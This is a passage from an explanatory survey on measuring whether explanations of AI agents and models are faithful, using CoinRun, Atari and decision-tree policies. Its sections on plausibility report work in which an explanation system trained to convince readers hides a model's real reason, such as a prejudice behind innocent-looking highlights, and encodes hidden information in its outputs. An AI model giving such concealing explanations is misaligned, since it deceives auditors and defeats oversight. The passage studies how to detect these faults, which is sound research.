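This explanation misidentifies the agent's goal despite having 94.6% fidelity, which most people would call accurate. A reader who believed it would wrongly conclude that the agent had learned the intended goal. "Go right" does score higher on the pool, but the gap is only 65 points multiplied by the share of moved-coin states. If 1% of the states are moved-coin states, the gap is 0.65 points, and a trivial improvement to the wrong explanation can reverse the order. For example, a version of "go to the coin" with a better clause about when to jump might match 99% of training states. It would score 98.3% on that pool, against 98.0% for "go right".

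Fidelity on shifted states therefore needs its own score. Even a sample of 40 moved-coin states would distinguish the two rules, since one would match the agent about 12 times and the other about 38. But someone has to know which states matter, as with varying the coin's position in training. If two rival explanations both score 98% in training, a researcher who hasn't thought of the coin can still search for states where the two predict different actions and see what the agent does there.

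Jacovi and Goldberg similarly recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it will deviate from the model on some inputs. They also point out that scoring an explanation by how well its predictions match the model's rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. That assumption fails on the CoinRun training levels, where agents with different goals can act the same way.

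A written explanation can be scored in a similar way if a reader turns it into predictions, as in counterfactual simulatability. The score then also depends on the reader. Saliency maps need a different kind of test because they only mark parts of an image as important.

### Removing the highlighted parts

A saliency map implies that the model's output depends more on some parts of the input than on others, and researchers can check this by deleting parts and watching the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two common measures. Let s(x) be the score, such as a probability, that the model gives to its chosen output on input x, and let R be the highlighted parts:

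comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

If the explanation is accurate, deleting R should lower the score a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only R should lower it very little, so sufficiency, despite its name, should be low. If a CoinRun agent's map highlights the coin, the natural test is to delete the coin. If the agent's behavior does not change at all, the coin did not drive its actions in that scene. Hilton and colleagues ran this type of test inside the network when they blinded their CoinRun agent to buzzsaws, which then made it fail many more levels.

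One weakness of these tests is that deletion produces inputs unlike anything the model has seen. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked the pixels of photographs step by step and tracked how quickly an image classifier got worse. They masked pixels either at random or starting with those ranked most important by GradCAM, a popular saliency method. The classifier deteriorated faster with random masking. The test therefore scores a random map as a better explanation than GradCAM's, probably because scattered holes spoil the whole picture, while masking the pixels GradCAM ranks highest leaves much of it intact.

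The same problem arises with text. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) asked a language model which of two statements was illogical. When they added random noise to the model's representation of the key words, it gave the two answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task. When they replaced those words with others that reversed the correct answer, the model switched its answer. Replacement therefore gives a clearer test of which information the model used. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies this idea to a model's written explanations. It changes one concept in a question at a time, measures the effect on the model's answers, and compares that effect with how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered.

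Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose an agent runs right whenever it can see either a coin or a wall. Removing only one of them changes nothing because the other is still there, so each test would suggest that the removed object is irrelevant. Shanklin and colleagues describe the same difficulty in credit scoring, where a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad seems to come from neither. The coin and the wall always appeared together in the CoinRun training levels, so anyone testing such an agent should remove them together as well as separately.

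### Altering the game

When an agent plays a game, researchers can change the game's state and have the game render the new image. This avoids grey patches and blurred spots, and researchers can use it to test claims about objects and strategies. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used this method to check what people infer from saliency maps.

Atrey and colleagues first collected 46 claims from 11 papers that had used saliency maps to interpret agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. They recommend writing each claim in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. They then tested three claims of this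 form on agents for two Atari games.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the bricks so the ball can get behind them. The agent's saliency map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested it had learned to aim there. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, keeping the tunnel intact. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel at about the same strength. Instead it became weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the pattern.

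The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent's own character, so perhaps the agent used the score to track where it was on its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it repeatedly, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes hurt the agent's play to differing degrees, often because it died early, yet the highlighting of the score changed little. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was at most 0.27. The maps correctly highlighted something that affected the agent, but they didn't indicate when it would fail.

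The third claim was that the Amidar agent watched for nearby enemies, because the maps seemed to highlight enemies as they approached. In this case, the pattern people had seen wasn't in the maps. Across 1,000 frames, there was no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its highlighting, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

These experiments cover one training algorithm and one network design from 2019, and the Breakout and enemy tests measured only the highlighting. The tests show that the maps don't support the claims about tunnels and enemies, but the agent might still aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish explanations on their own. This seems the right way to use them when looking for wrong goals. If a map highlights the score, a researcher has a reason to build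 levels with a different score and can use the agent's behaviour in them as evidence.

Altering a game can also change more than the researcher intended. Atrey and colleagues borrow the term "fat-hand" for such interventions. The mismatch between game versions in jbkjr and Langosco's moved-coin test may be an example.

### Randomising the network

The tests so far check one explanation of one model. Another approach is to check the method that produces the explanations, by destroying what the model has learned and generating the saliency map again. If the map barely changes, the original can't have contained much information about what the model had learned.

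Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two versions of this test on image classifiers. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, from the output to the input (17 stages for a large classifier of photographs), and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network could only memorise the labels, so it scored above 95% on its training images and no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

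Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed. In the first test, its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp transitions without a trained model.

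Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over scaled versions of the image and multiplies the total by the image, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the output, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The multiplication leaves traces of the image in the map, so a person could easily believe that the network was still responding to the bird.

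A coin is a bright object with sharp edges, so a saliency method that behaves like an edge detector would highlight it for every agent, including one that runs past coins and one that has learned nothing. A researcher who expected the agent to seek coins would mistake the highlighting for confirmation.

Later work has made the test's results harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that they depend on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the right answer, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. On that task, the test gave no reason to prefer either method. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that randomising the upper layers leaves some of the network's activity much as it was, so an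 accurate map should stay partly the same. It also argues that a method can do well by adding random noise to its maps, because noisy maps don't resemble one another.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier and takes the low similarity between maps as a sign that they highlight the regions the model really uses. That conclusion is too strong, because passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, and such a map could still describe them badly. For detecting wrong goals, it would be more informative to borrow the two-object design and compare maps from two competent agents, one trained to seek coins and one that runs right. If a method produces the same map for both, it can't help anyone tell them apart.

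### Why measures of fidelity disagree

The available tests often disagree about which of two explanations is more accurate, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that the disagreement can be total. Their example is a model with four features that are each on or off. Its score is 20 when all four are on. Switching off only the first, second, third or fourth feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Three explanations assign different importance to the features, and three measures evaluate them.

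| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Error in predicting the effect of each single removal (lower is better) | Drop in score with only the top two features kept (lower is better) | Drop in score with the top two features removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best by one measure, and none of the measures is mistaken. They favor different explanations because the features work in combination. Removing feature 1 lowers the score more than removing any other single feature, but features 1 and 2 without the others produce a score of only 1. The answer to "Which features matter most?" therefore depends on whether it means which features have the largest effect when removed one at a time, which few best support the output on their own, or which few lower the score most when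 removed together.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most such disagreements have this source. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation should be accurate about the model, but this leaves open what the explanation claims, which inputs to compare, and how to combine the results into one number. They think these choices have to depend on what the explanation is for.

They illustrate this with the reasons that American lenders must give when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the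 heavy use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. Equal division may be a fair way to assign responsibility for the score and still be a poor guide for an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

As in tests on readers, a check meant to detect wrong goals should compare the explanation with the agent in states where the candidate goals would lead to different actions. The final score should not average those states with thousands of ordinary ones.

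Measures for written explanations also give conflicting results. Yeo and colleagues compared chat models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters on common-sense questions. One measure, which checks whether the same input words influenced the answer and the explanation, fell from 89 for the smaller model to 15 for the larger. Another inserts words into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions them when they change the answer. It rose slightly, from 57 to 59, so the two measures rank the models' fidelity in opposite orders. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) responds to this kind of difference by using both a graded score that combines several signals and a yes-or-no test based on edits to the input, and treating them as measures of different aspects of fidelity.

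That is reasonable if each measure captures some real aspect of fidelity, but that assumption also needs checking. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built cases where the more faithful explanation is known. They give one model the false belief that Berlin is the capital of France and another the false belief that it is London. Both models should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. "Because Berlin is the capital" is then a faithful explanation for the first model but not for the second. For the first model, a good measure should score this explanation higher than the one about London.

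They tested seven measures in this way, on tasks that included fact checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning. All seven often did no better than random guessing, though graded measures did better than yes-or-no ones. The main experiments used two fairly small language models, changed their beliefs through the prompt, and relied on explanations that the researchers had constructed to fit each belief. If the prompt failed to change a model's belief, even a perfect measure would score badly. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a fidelity score for a written explanation until someone has shown that the measure can recognise a false one.

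The same check would be possible with agents whose goals are known. If an agent has been shown to run past moved coins, a useful measure should score "go right" higher than "go to the coin". If it doesn't, a high score isn't evidence that an explanation names the right goal.

### How a reader can miss the fault anyway

A reader may reject an explanation because it looks wrong, even if it has high fidelity on both ordinary and shifted states. Wang and Wang show how this can happen with a simple classifier of handwritten digits whose workings they could display exactly. They changed the weights on the top left pixel so that it contributed strongly and equally to every digit's score. The classifier's answers and its 79.51% accuracy stayed the same, but the exact map of its workings now peaked in an empty corner. On a common test that counts how often a map's strongest point lies on the object,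 the score fell from 100% to 0%.

The test treated an odd feature of the model as a fault in the explanation, and a person can make the same mistake. Someone who expects a CoinRun agent to look at coins may decide that a map highlighting only the end wall is broken, even though the map is accurate and the agent has the wrong goal. People tend to favour explanations that match their own idea of how the model should work, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to keep human judgements of quality out of tests of fidelity.

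A reader can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate explanation. "Go right" describes the agent in the invented example almost perfectly, but a reader who has only seen levels with the coin on the right may think the agent goes right to get the coin. To notice the fault, the reader has to imagine a level with the coin somewhere else and work out what the agent would do there. The fidelity score doesn't measure whether readers do this, because it only compares the explanation with the agent.

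An explanation that helps readers is not necessarily accurate, either. The guess that the CoinRun agent heads for the end wall, for example, is inaccurate but can help them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a more extreme case, in which a system highlights random meaningful words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust the classifier when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers.

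When testing for wrong goals, it makes sense to measure fidelity and uplift on the same agents. If readers miss the fault and the explanation has low fidelity on shifted states, the explanation needs to be more accurate. If readers miss the fault even though fidelity on those states is high, more accuracy won't help much, and researchers should look at how they present the explanation and what they ask readers to do with it.

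## Why a convincing explanation can hide a wrong goal

Asking people whether an explanation seems good is much easier than measuring fidelity or uplift, but it measures only plausibility. Relying on plausibility to detect wrong goals is dangerous because a convincing explanation can be inaccurate. People expect an agent to pursue its intended goal, so they tend to believe an explanation that names that goal, even when the agent has learned a different one.

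### The argument for judging plausibility and fidelity separately

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the idea of a "faithful" explanation, one that accurately describes how a model reached its decision, back to 1985. In 2020 they found that many researchers still confused faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, or didn't state which they were measuring. For example, researchers can explain a model by training a second program on explanations that people have written. That program learns to write convincing text, but nothing in its training ties the text to how the model reached its decision. Readers can't judge faithfulness from the text either, because they don't already know how the model reached its decision, so their ratings measure plausibility even when researchers ask about accuracy.

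Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They write that a convincing but false explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". They don't spell out the comparison with other cases, but the reasoning seems sound. A judge with no explanation knows that the model's reasons are unknown, and a judge with a bizarre explanation has cause to doubt it, but a judge with a convincing false explanation has no reason to look further. An auditor who reads that the CoinRun agent goes to the coin has no reason to look further either.

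Training a system to be convincing can also teach it to conceal its reasons, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They consider a classifier of film reviews with two parts. A selector highlights some words, and a predictor decides from those words alone whether the review is positive. Suppose the selector has learned that reviews mentioning Iran are usually negative. It is then given a favourable review of a film about Iranian history, whose writer was only "disappointed" that the film was so short. People wouldn't highlight "Iran" as a reason to call the review negative, so a selector trained to imitate human highlights will judge the review negative because of "Iran" but highlight "disappointed". To the reader, the prejudice will look like an innocent misreading. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that making AI explanations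 more plausible is an ethical issue, because readers want to understand the decision, and persuading them that it was right doesn't help them do that.

The review is an invented example, but the paper also reports an experiment on whether highlights can carry hidden information. A separate network was trained to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights, without seeing the words. On film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, the network was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. The positions therefore carried information about the decision, but the experiment doesn't show that the predictor used it.

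One could object that an accurate explanation is useless if nobody understands it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how this could happen with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. A second program tries to reconstruct the activity from the text, and training rewards both the tool and the second program when the reconstruction succeeds. They could succeed by using a code that people can't understand.

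Jacovi and Goldberg agree that fidelity isn't enough. They want the conclusions people naturally draw from an explanation to match what the model does, and they stress that people readily see intentions in behaviour. In a 1944 experiment, participants even attributed emotions and intentions to moving geometric shapes. Someone who reads a false purpose into an accurate explanation will make wrong predictions about the agent, but may still find the explanation convincing.

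### How plausibility enters an evaluation

Satisfaction ratings are the most visible example of measuring an explanation's plausibility. In the Ms. Pacman study, people's ratings of the explanations did not correspond to how accurately they identified the agents' goals. Other methods look more objective but also measure plausibility.

One way to evaluate explanations is to compare them with human annotations. People mark the words or image regions that they think justify an answer, and an explanation scores well if it highlights the same ones. This assumes that the model uses the evidence a person would use. Jacovi and Goldberg object that an explanation must also work when the model is wrong, and human annotations only indicate what the model should have done.

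Wang and Wang, whose change to a corner pixel ruined an annotation score, give a second example. They altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, so that an untrained network's accuracy rose from 0.10% to 99.96%. Saliency maps for a trained network highlighted the objects in the photographs, but maps for the untrained one didn't. The saliency method would get a lower annotation score for this. But the untrained network's maps may well be accurate, because it has never learned to detect objects.

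Researchers also use language models as judges. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o grade explanations by agreeing or disagreeing with six statements, including that the explanation of how the AI model works is accurate. GPT-4o received the question, the answer choices, the model's answer, the explanation and some human-written explanations for reference, but no information about the model's internals, so its accuracy grade could only reflect how sensible the explanation seemed. Yeo and colleagues rightly call the total score plausibility and measure fidelity separately, but anyone who looked only at the accuracy grade could easily mistake it for a measure of fidelity.

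Yeo and colleagues then compared the two measures across six versions of the language model Gemma 2. Versions with more plausible explanations also tended to have higher fidelity, especially on common-sense questions. This is some evidence that plausibility is a usable guide to fidelity, but they urge caution because the sample is so small. The versions also differ in size and in whether their developers had tuned them to follow instructions. Larger and tuned models did better on both measures, so general ability might explain the whole correlation. The result doesn't establish that the more convincing of two explanations for the same decision is the more accurate one.

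But other work suggests that explanations can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares ways of guiding a model's training with explanations, in a setting where the model could take a known shortcut. Two of the methods improved plausibility more consistently than fidelity. A third could make the model more robust when the shortcut stopped working, but also lower the fidelity of its explanations. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) worry that demand for user-friendly language models is making their explanations more convincing but less accurate. They point to training on human feedback, which teaches models to write the way people reason. They argue that this trade-off exists but do not measure it.

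### When people expect the intended goal

Even a strong correlation between plausibility and fidelity would give little reassurance to someone looking for wrong goals. Suppose there are two agents, two explanations, and a reader who has seen only levels with the coin at the right-hand end and assumes that training worked.

| What the agent does | Explanation | Accurate? | Convincing to this reader? |
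|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks coins | "It goes to the coin" | Yes | Yes |
| Seeks coins | "It runs right" | No | No |
| Runs right | "It goes to the coin" | No | Yes |
| Runs right | "It runs right" | Yes | No |

The convincing explanation is accurate for the agent that seeks coins but false for the agent that runs right, whose accurate explanation sounds odd. If most agents have the intended goal, a researcher who compares plausibility with fidelity across all of them will find that the two measures agree well. For example, if 50 of 1,000 agents have wrong goals, a program that explains every agent by its intended goal is right about the other 950. Readers will find its output convincing, but it can't help them detect any of the 50 wrong goals.

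Choosing the explanations that readers prefer makes this worse. Suppose a developer has two candidate explanations for each agent, one naming the intended goal and the other a rival goal, and only one of them is accurate. The developer keeps the one readers prefer, which names the intended goal 80% of the time. The developer therefore keeps the accurate explanation for 80% of the sound agents but only 20% of the agents with wrong goals, where a coin toss would average 50%. The overall figure hides this problem because 77% of the chosen explanations are accurate across all 1,000 agents.

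This example assumes that readers haven't seen the agent in shifted states. Anyone who has watched it run past several coins will no longer find the explanation "it goes to the coin" convincing.

The writer of an explanation can make the same assumption as the reader. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, had GPT-4 explain agents in a simulated search and rescue task. An engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims in a grid of 20 rooms. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, others explored every room first, and some walked a fixed route and ignored both. GPT-4 received one of three things:

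- a path through a decision tree that approximated the agent's policy
- samples of the agent's behaviour
- no information about the agent's policy, only the task and the current situation

Some test situations were ambiguous because an agent that explored first would take the same action as one that rescued people immediately. When the agent was an explorer, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 90% of cases with the decision path, but in none with the samples or with no information, because it assumed the agent was there to rescue people. When the agent was a rescuer, GPT-4 identified the strategy in at least 60% of cases in every condition. Each percentage comes from only 20 explanations, but the difference between 90% and zero is too large to dismiss.

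Exploring first is more an unexpected strategy than a wrong goal. Walking past victims is closer to a real failure. GPT-4 recognised this behaviour in 80% of cases with the decision path, 5% with the samples and 0% with no information. With the samples, it predicted more than half of the agents' next moves, which was better than with the decision path, but it never identified the reason for a move. A test based on next moves would therefore have favoured the explanations that missed the fault. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their human participants also often assumed that an agent would rescue victims at once.

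### Preferences and false details

Zhang and colleagues also tested which explanations people prefer. Forty participants gave 1,106 answers. For each answer, they saw what the agent did, the situation before and after, and two explanations, then chose the more helpful explanation or called it a tie. They generally preferred explanations based on the decision tree to those based on samples of behaviour. Half of the sample-based explanations contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning, yet participants liked these about as much as the ones without errors. Participants could have noticed that an explanation didn't fit, because they saw what happened next, but they either missed the errors or weren't bothered by them.

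In a follow-up study, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities and also measured usefulness. They had 29 participants predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation, and mark anything in it that seemed false or illogical. In a separate task, participants compared pairs of explanations. The odds of a correct prediction (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 14 times higher with tree-based explanations than with sample-based ones, yet participants showed no significant preference between the two. They preferred a human expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, but their predictions were not significantly better with the expert's explanations.

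The odds of a correct prediction were also four times higher with tree-based explanations than with no explanation. Together, the two ratios suggest that sample-based explanations made people's predictions worse than no explanation did, though Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison. In interviews, some participants admitted that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they had still rated it as equal or better because it could have been true of some other agent. An auditor who used that standard could accept a false explanation of the agent being audited.

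Zhang and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that people can't reliably detect invented details. Participants were somewhat more likely to mark an explanation that contained an error, with an odds ratio of 1.62, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 10. People might therefore be quite good at spotting errors or worse than chance. The finding about preferences is firmer, because the same participants' predictions showed a large difference that didn't appear in their votes. But the earlier study did find a preference for the tree-based explanations, so votes sometimes favor the better method, though not reliably.

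### Accepting wrong advice

Researchers have run much larger experiments on people who use AI advice. A person who accepts a wrong recommendation because its explanation is convincing is much like an auditor who clears a bad agent, although an auditor judges a whole pattern of behaviour rather than a single answer.

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that made people accept more advice would have raised their score, even if it didn't help them recognise bad advice.

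Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains from good advice and losses from bad advice roughly cancelled out. In a pilot with 50 people per condition, this effect was weaker when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer.

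*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a perfectly accurate explanation. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices using a simple formula that added up weighted features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions, but both groups got the same predictions. Two apartments at the end of the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them far too high. Participants who saw a short formula were the best at guessing its predictions, but those who saw the formula were worse at correcting its mistakes on these two apartments than those who saw only the predictions.

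Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted people from the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when people saw a note that the apartments were unusual. People weren't misled by a false explanation, and the formula didn't make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments. The experiments are still a warning for tests of explanations, because the same display helped people predict the model but made them worse at detecting its errors.

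Recent experiments show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 69.9% of correct advice without written explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. If every departure from the advice counts as a flag, explanations made people more reluctant to reject advice (the criterion c rose from about 0.39 to 0.49) and at most slightly better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rose from about 0.27 to 0.35). The paper warns against reading its results as evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

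How often an explanation misleads people also depends on its form and on their background. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that text explanations were the most likely to mislead people without AI experience into trusting a wrong suggestion, at a rate of 73.3%. For people with AI experience, bar charts misled most often, at 59.0%. Text also seemed the most convincing form to the inexperienced group when the AI was right, which again suggests that it persuaded people without helping them tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

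Explanations don't always increase overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a study titled *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. An explanation could plausibly do this by making the AI's advice easy to check. If an AI claims that 8,633 isn't prime because it equals 89 times 97, anyone can verify the claim in a minute. But if an AI only highlights one sentence in a long review, the reader still has to read the rest to check its advice.

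People also have to do the checking. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of an AI's suggestions, and eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanations and less at the shift plan itself. They accepted about as many suggestions as before. The paper calls the explanation a "reassurance cue" that people didn't evaluate as evidence. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, by contrast, participants had to estimate each price before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

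An explanation of an agent could be easier to check if it included a prediction that might prove it wrong. For example, "it goes to the coin" is easier to test if the explanation adds "so it will turn back if the coin is behind it". A reader can then run the agent on a level where the coin is behind it. If the agent keeps moving right, the explanation is false, even if it sounded sensible.

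## Rules, trees and temporal logic as explanations of an agent

A program can run a full set of rules or a decision tree in place of the agent. A decision tree is a set of tests in which each answer leads to another test or to an action. Most agents are neural networks, which contain no explicit rules of this kind. Researchers therefore either fit a tree to a trained network's decisions or train an agent whose policy is a tree from the start.

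### Copying a network into a tree

The simplest way to copy a network is to run it, record each state along with the network's action, and fit a tree to these pairs. But the tree will sometimes act differently, and one odd move can take it into states that the network never visited, where the recorded pairs offer no guidance. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a loop known as DAgger:

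1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree to these pairs.
3. Let the tree play, record the states it reaches, and look up what the network would have done in each of them.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit another tree, and go back to step 3.

Kohler and colleagues' system, INTERPRETER, fits ten trees in this way, each on 10,000 steps of play, keeps the tree that scores best, and translates it into a short Python program. VIPER, an older and widely used method, also gives more weight to states where a bad action would lose more reward. Kohler and colleagues found that this weighting made little difference to how well their trees played.

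A tree can only test the quantities it receives. In Pong, whether to move up depends on how high the paddle is compared with the ball, but an ordinary tree compares one quantity at a time with a fixed number. INTERPRETER therefore adds the difference between every pair of quantities to the tree's inputs. No tree came close to the networks' scores on the Atari games without these differences, but programs with 64 nodes that used them matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. No program of that size matched the networks at Tennis or at controlling a simulated walking robot. A bigger tree can copy a network more closely, but it soon becomes too hard for people to follow. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, note that VIPER's trees have 1,000 nodes.

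The list of quantities also limits which faults an explanation can reveal. Kohler and colleagues read the positions of objects from the game's memory, so their programs refer to where the ball really is. If a network that plays from the screen mistook something else for the ball, a tree built on the true positions could not express the mistake. They also note that if the list leaves out a quantity, such as the oxygen level in the submarine game Seaquest, no rule can mention it.

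A copy can also match all of a policy's actions but misrepresent the reasons for them. Kohler and colleagues copied a human expert's policy for fertilising maize, which, as they describe it, applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The extracted program took the same actions as the expert's policy, but every condition in it compares nitrogen with something else, such as the number of days since planting or the weight of the grain. Someone reading the program would think that the expert responds to the state of the crop, when the expert follows a fixed schedule. Kohler and colleagues report that the quantities the program relies on most fit agronomic principles and that a specialist validated them, which makes the program plausible but not an accurate account of the expert's policy.

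The same thing could easily happen with a wrong goal. "Go to the coin" and "go right" agree on the CoinRun training levels, so the fitting algorithm has little basis for choosing between them. The states the tree itself reaches also come from those levels. A copied tree can reveal which goal the network learned only if someone includes shifted states in the fitting data.

### Training a tree from the start

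If the policy is itself a tree, the tree shows exactly how the agent chooses its actions. Such a policy is hard to train because reinforcement learning usually makes many small adjustments, each of which should have a small effect, while a test in a tree switches abruptly from one answer to the other.

SYMPOL, Marton and colleagues' method, deals with this by treating each test in two ways. When the agent acts, the test of a quantity x against a threshold τ is

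answer = 1/(1 + e^−(x − τ)), rounded to 0 or 1

so the agent always follows a single branch. When the training algorithm works out how to adjust τ, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve. A similar trick selects which quantity each test uses. During training, a separate neural network estimates how much reward to expect, but it does not choose actions. A SYMPOL tree could have up to 255 nodes, but after removing redundant branches the trees had 50.5 on average.

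Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with ordinary networks and with trees copied from those networks, averaging the reward over 25 episodes. The copied trees had a maximum depth of five or eight tests.

| Task | Network | Copy, depth 5 | Copy, depth 8 | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
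| Crossing a gap in lava (larger grid) | 0.760 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.953 |
| DistShift, a grid with lava and a fixed goal | 0.951 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.939 |

On the pendulum, the copies play so much worse than the network that they can't be accurate accounts of it. SYMPOL avoids this loss because the tree that people read is the one that acts. On the spacecraft task, however, the network does far better than any tree. Marton and colleagues think that trees suit grids with distinct objects better than tasks governed by physics. SYMPOL also can't explain a network that a developer already uses. The developer would have to replace the network with a tree and accept any drop in performance.

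### Faults that researchers found by reading rules

The most convincing discovery of this kind is that the Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues built agents that list the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and use a decision tree to choose an action from these relations. For one screen, they followed the path through the tree and saw that the choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and depended little on the ball. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a short delay, so the two heights have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle a more dependable cue.

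Delfosse and colleagues describe this fault as previously unknown, and nothing suggests that they set out to find it. They confirmed it by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Their own agents and ordinary networks that play from the screen both dropped to random play. Reading one agent's rules therefore led them to a test that exposed the same fault in others. When they removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again, the new agents could play with the opponent visible or invisible.

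It is less clear that the Pong agents had a wrong goal in the strict sense, since an agent that misgeneralises its goal stays competent. An agent that plays at random when the opponent disappears may just have lost the information it relies on. A version of the game where the opponent stops moving after returning the ball could help settle this. An agent whose goal is to stay level with the other paddle should line up with it and let the ball go past. A low score alone wouldn't show whether the agent did this, so someone would have to watch it play.

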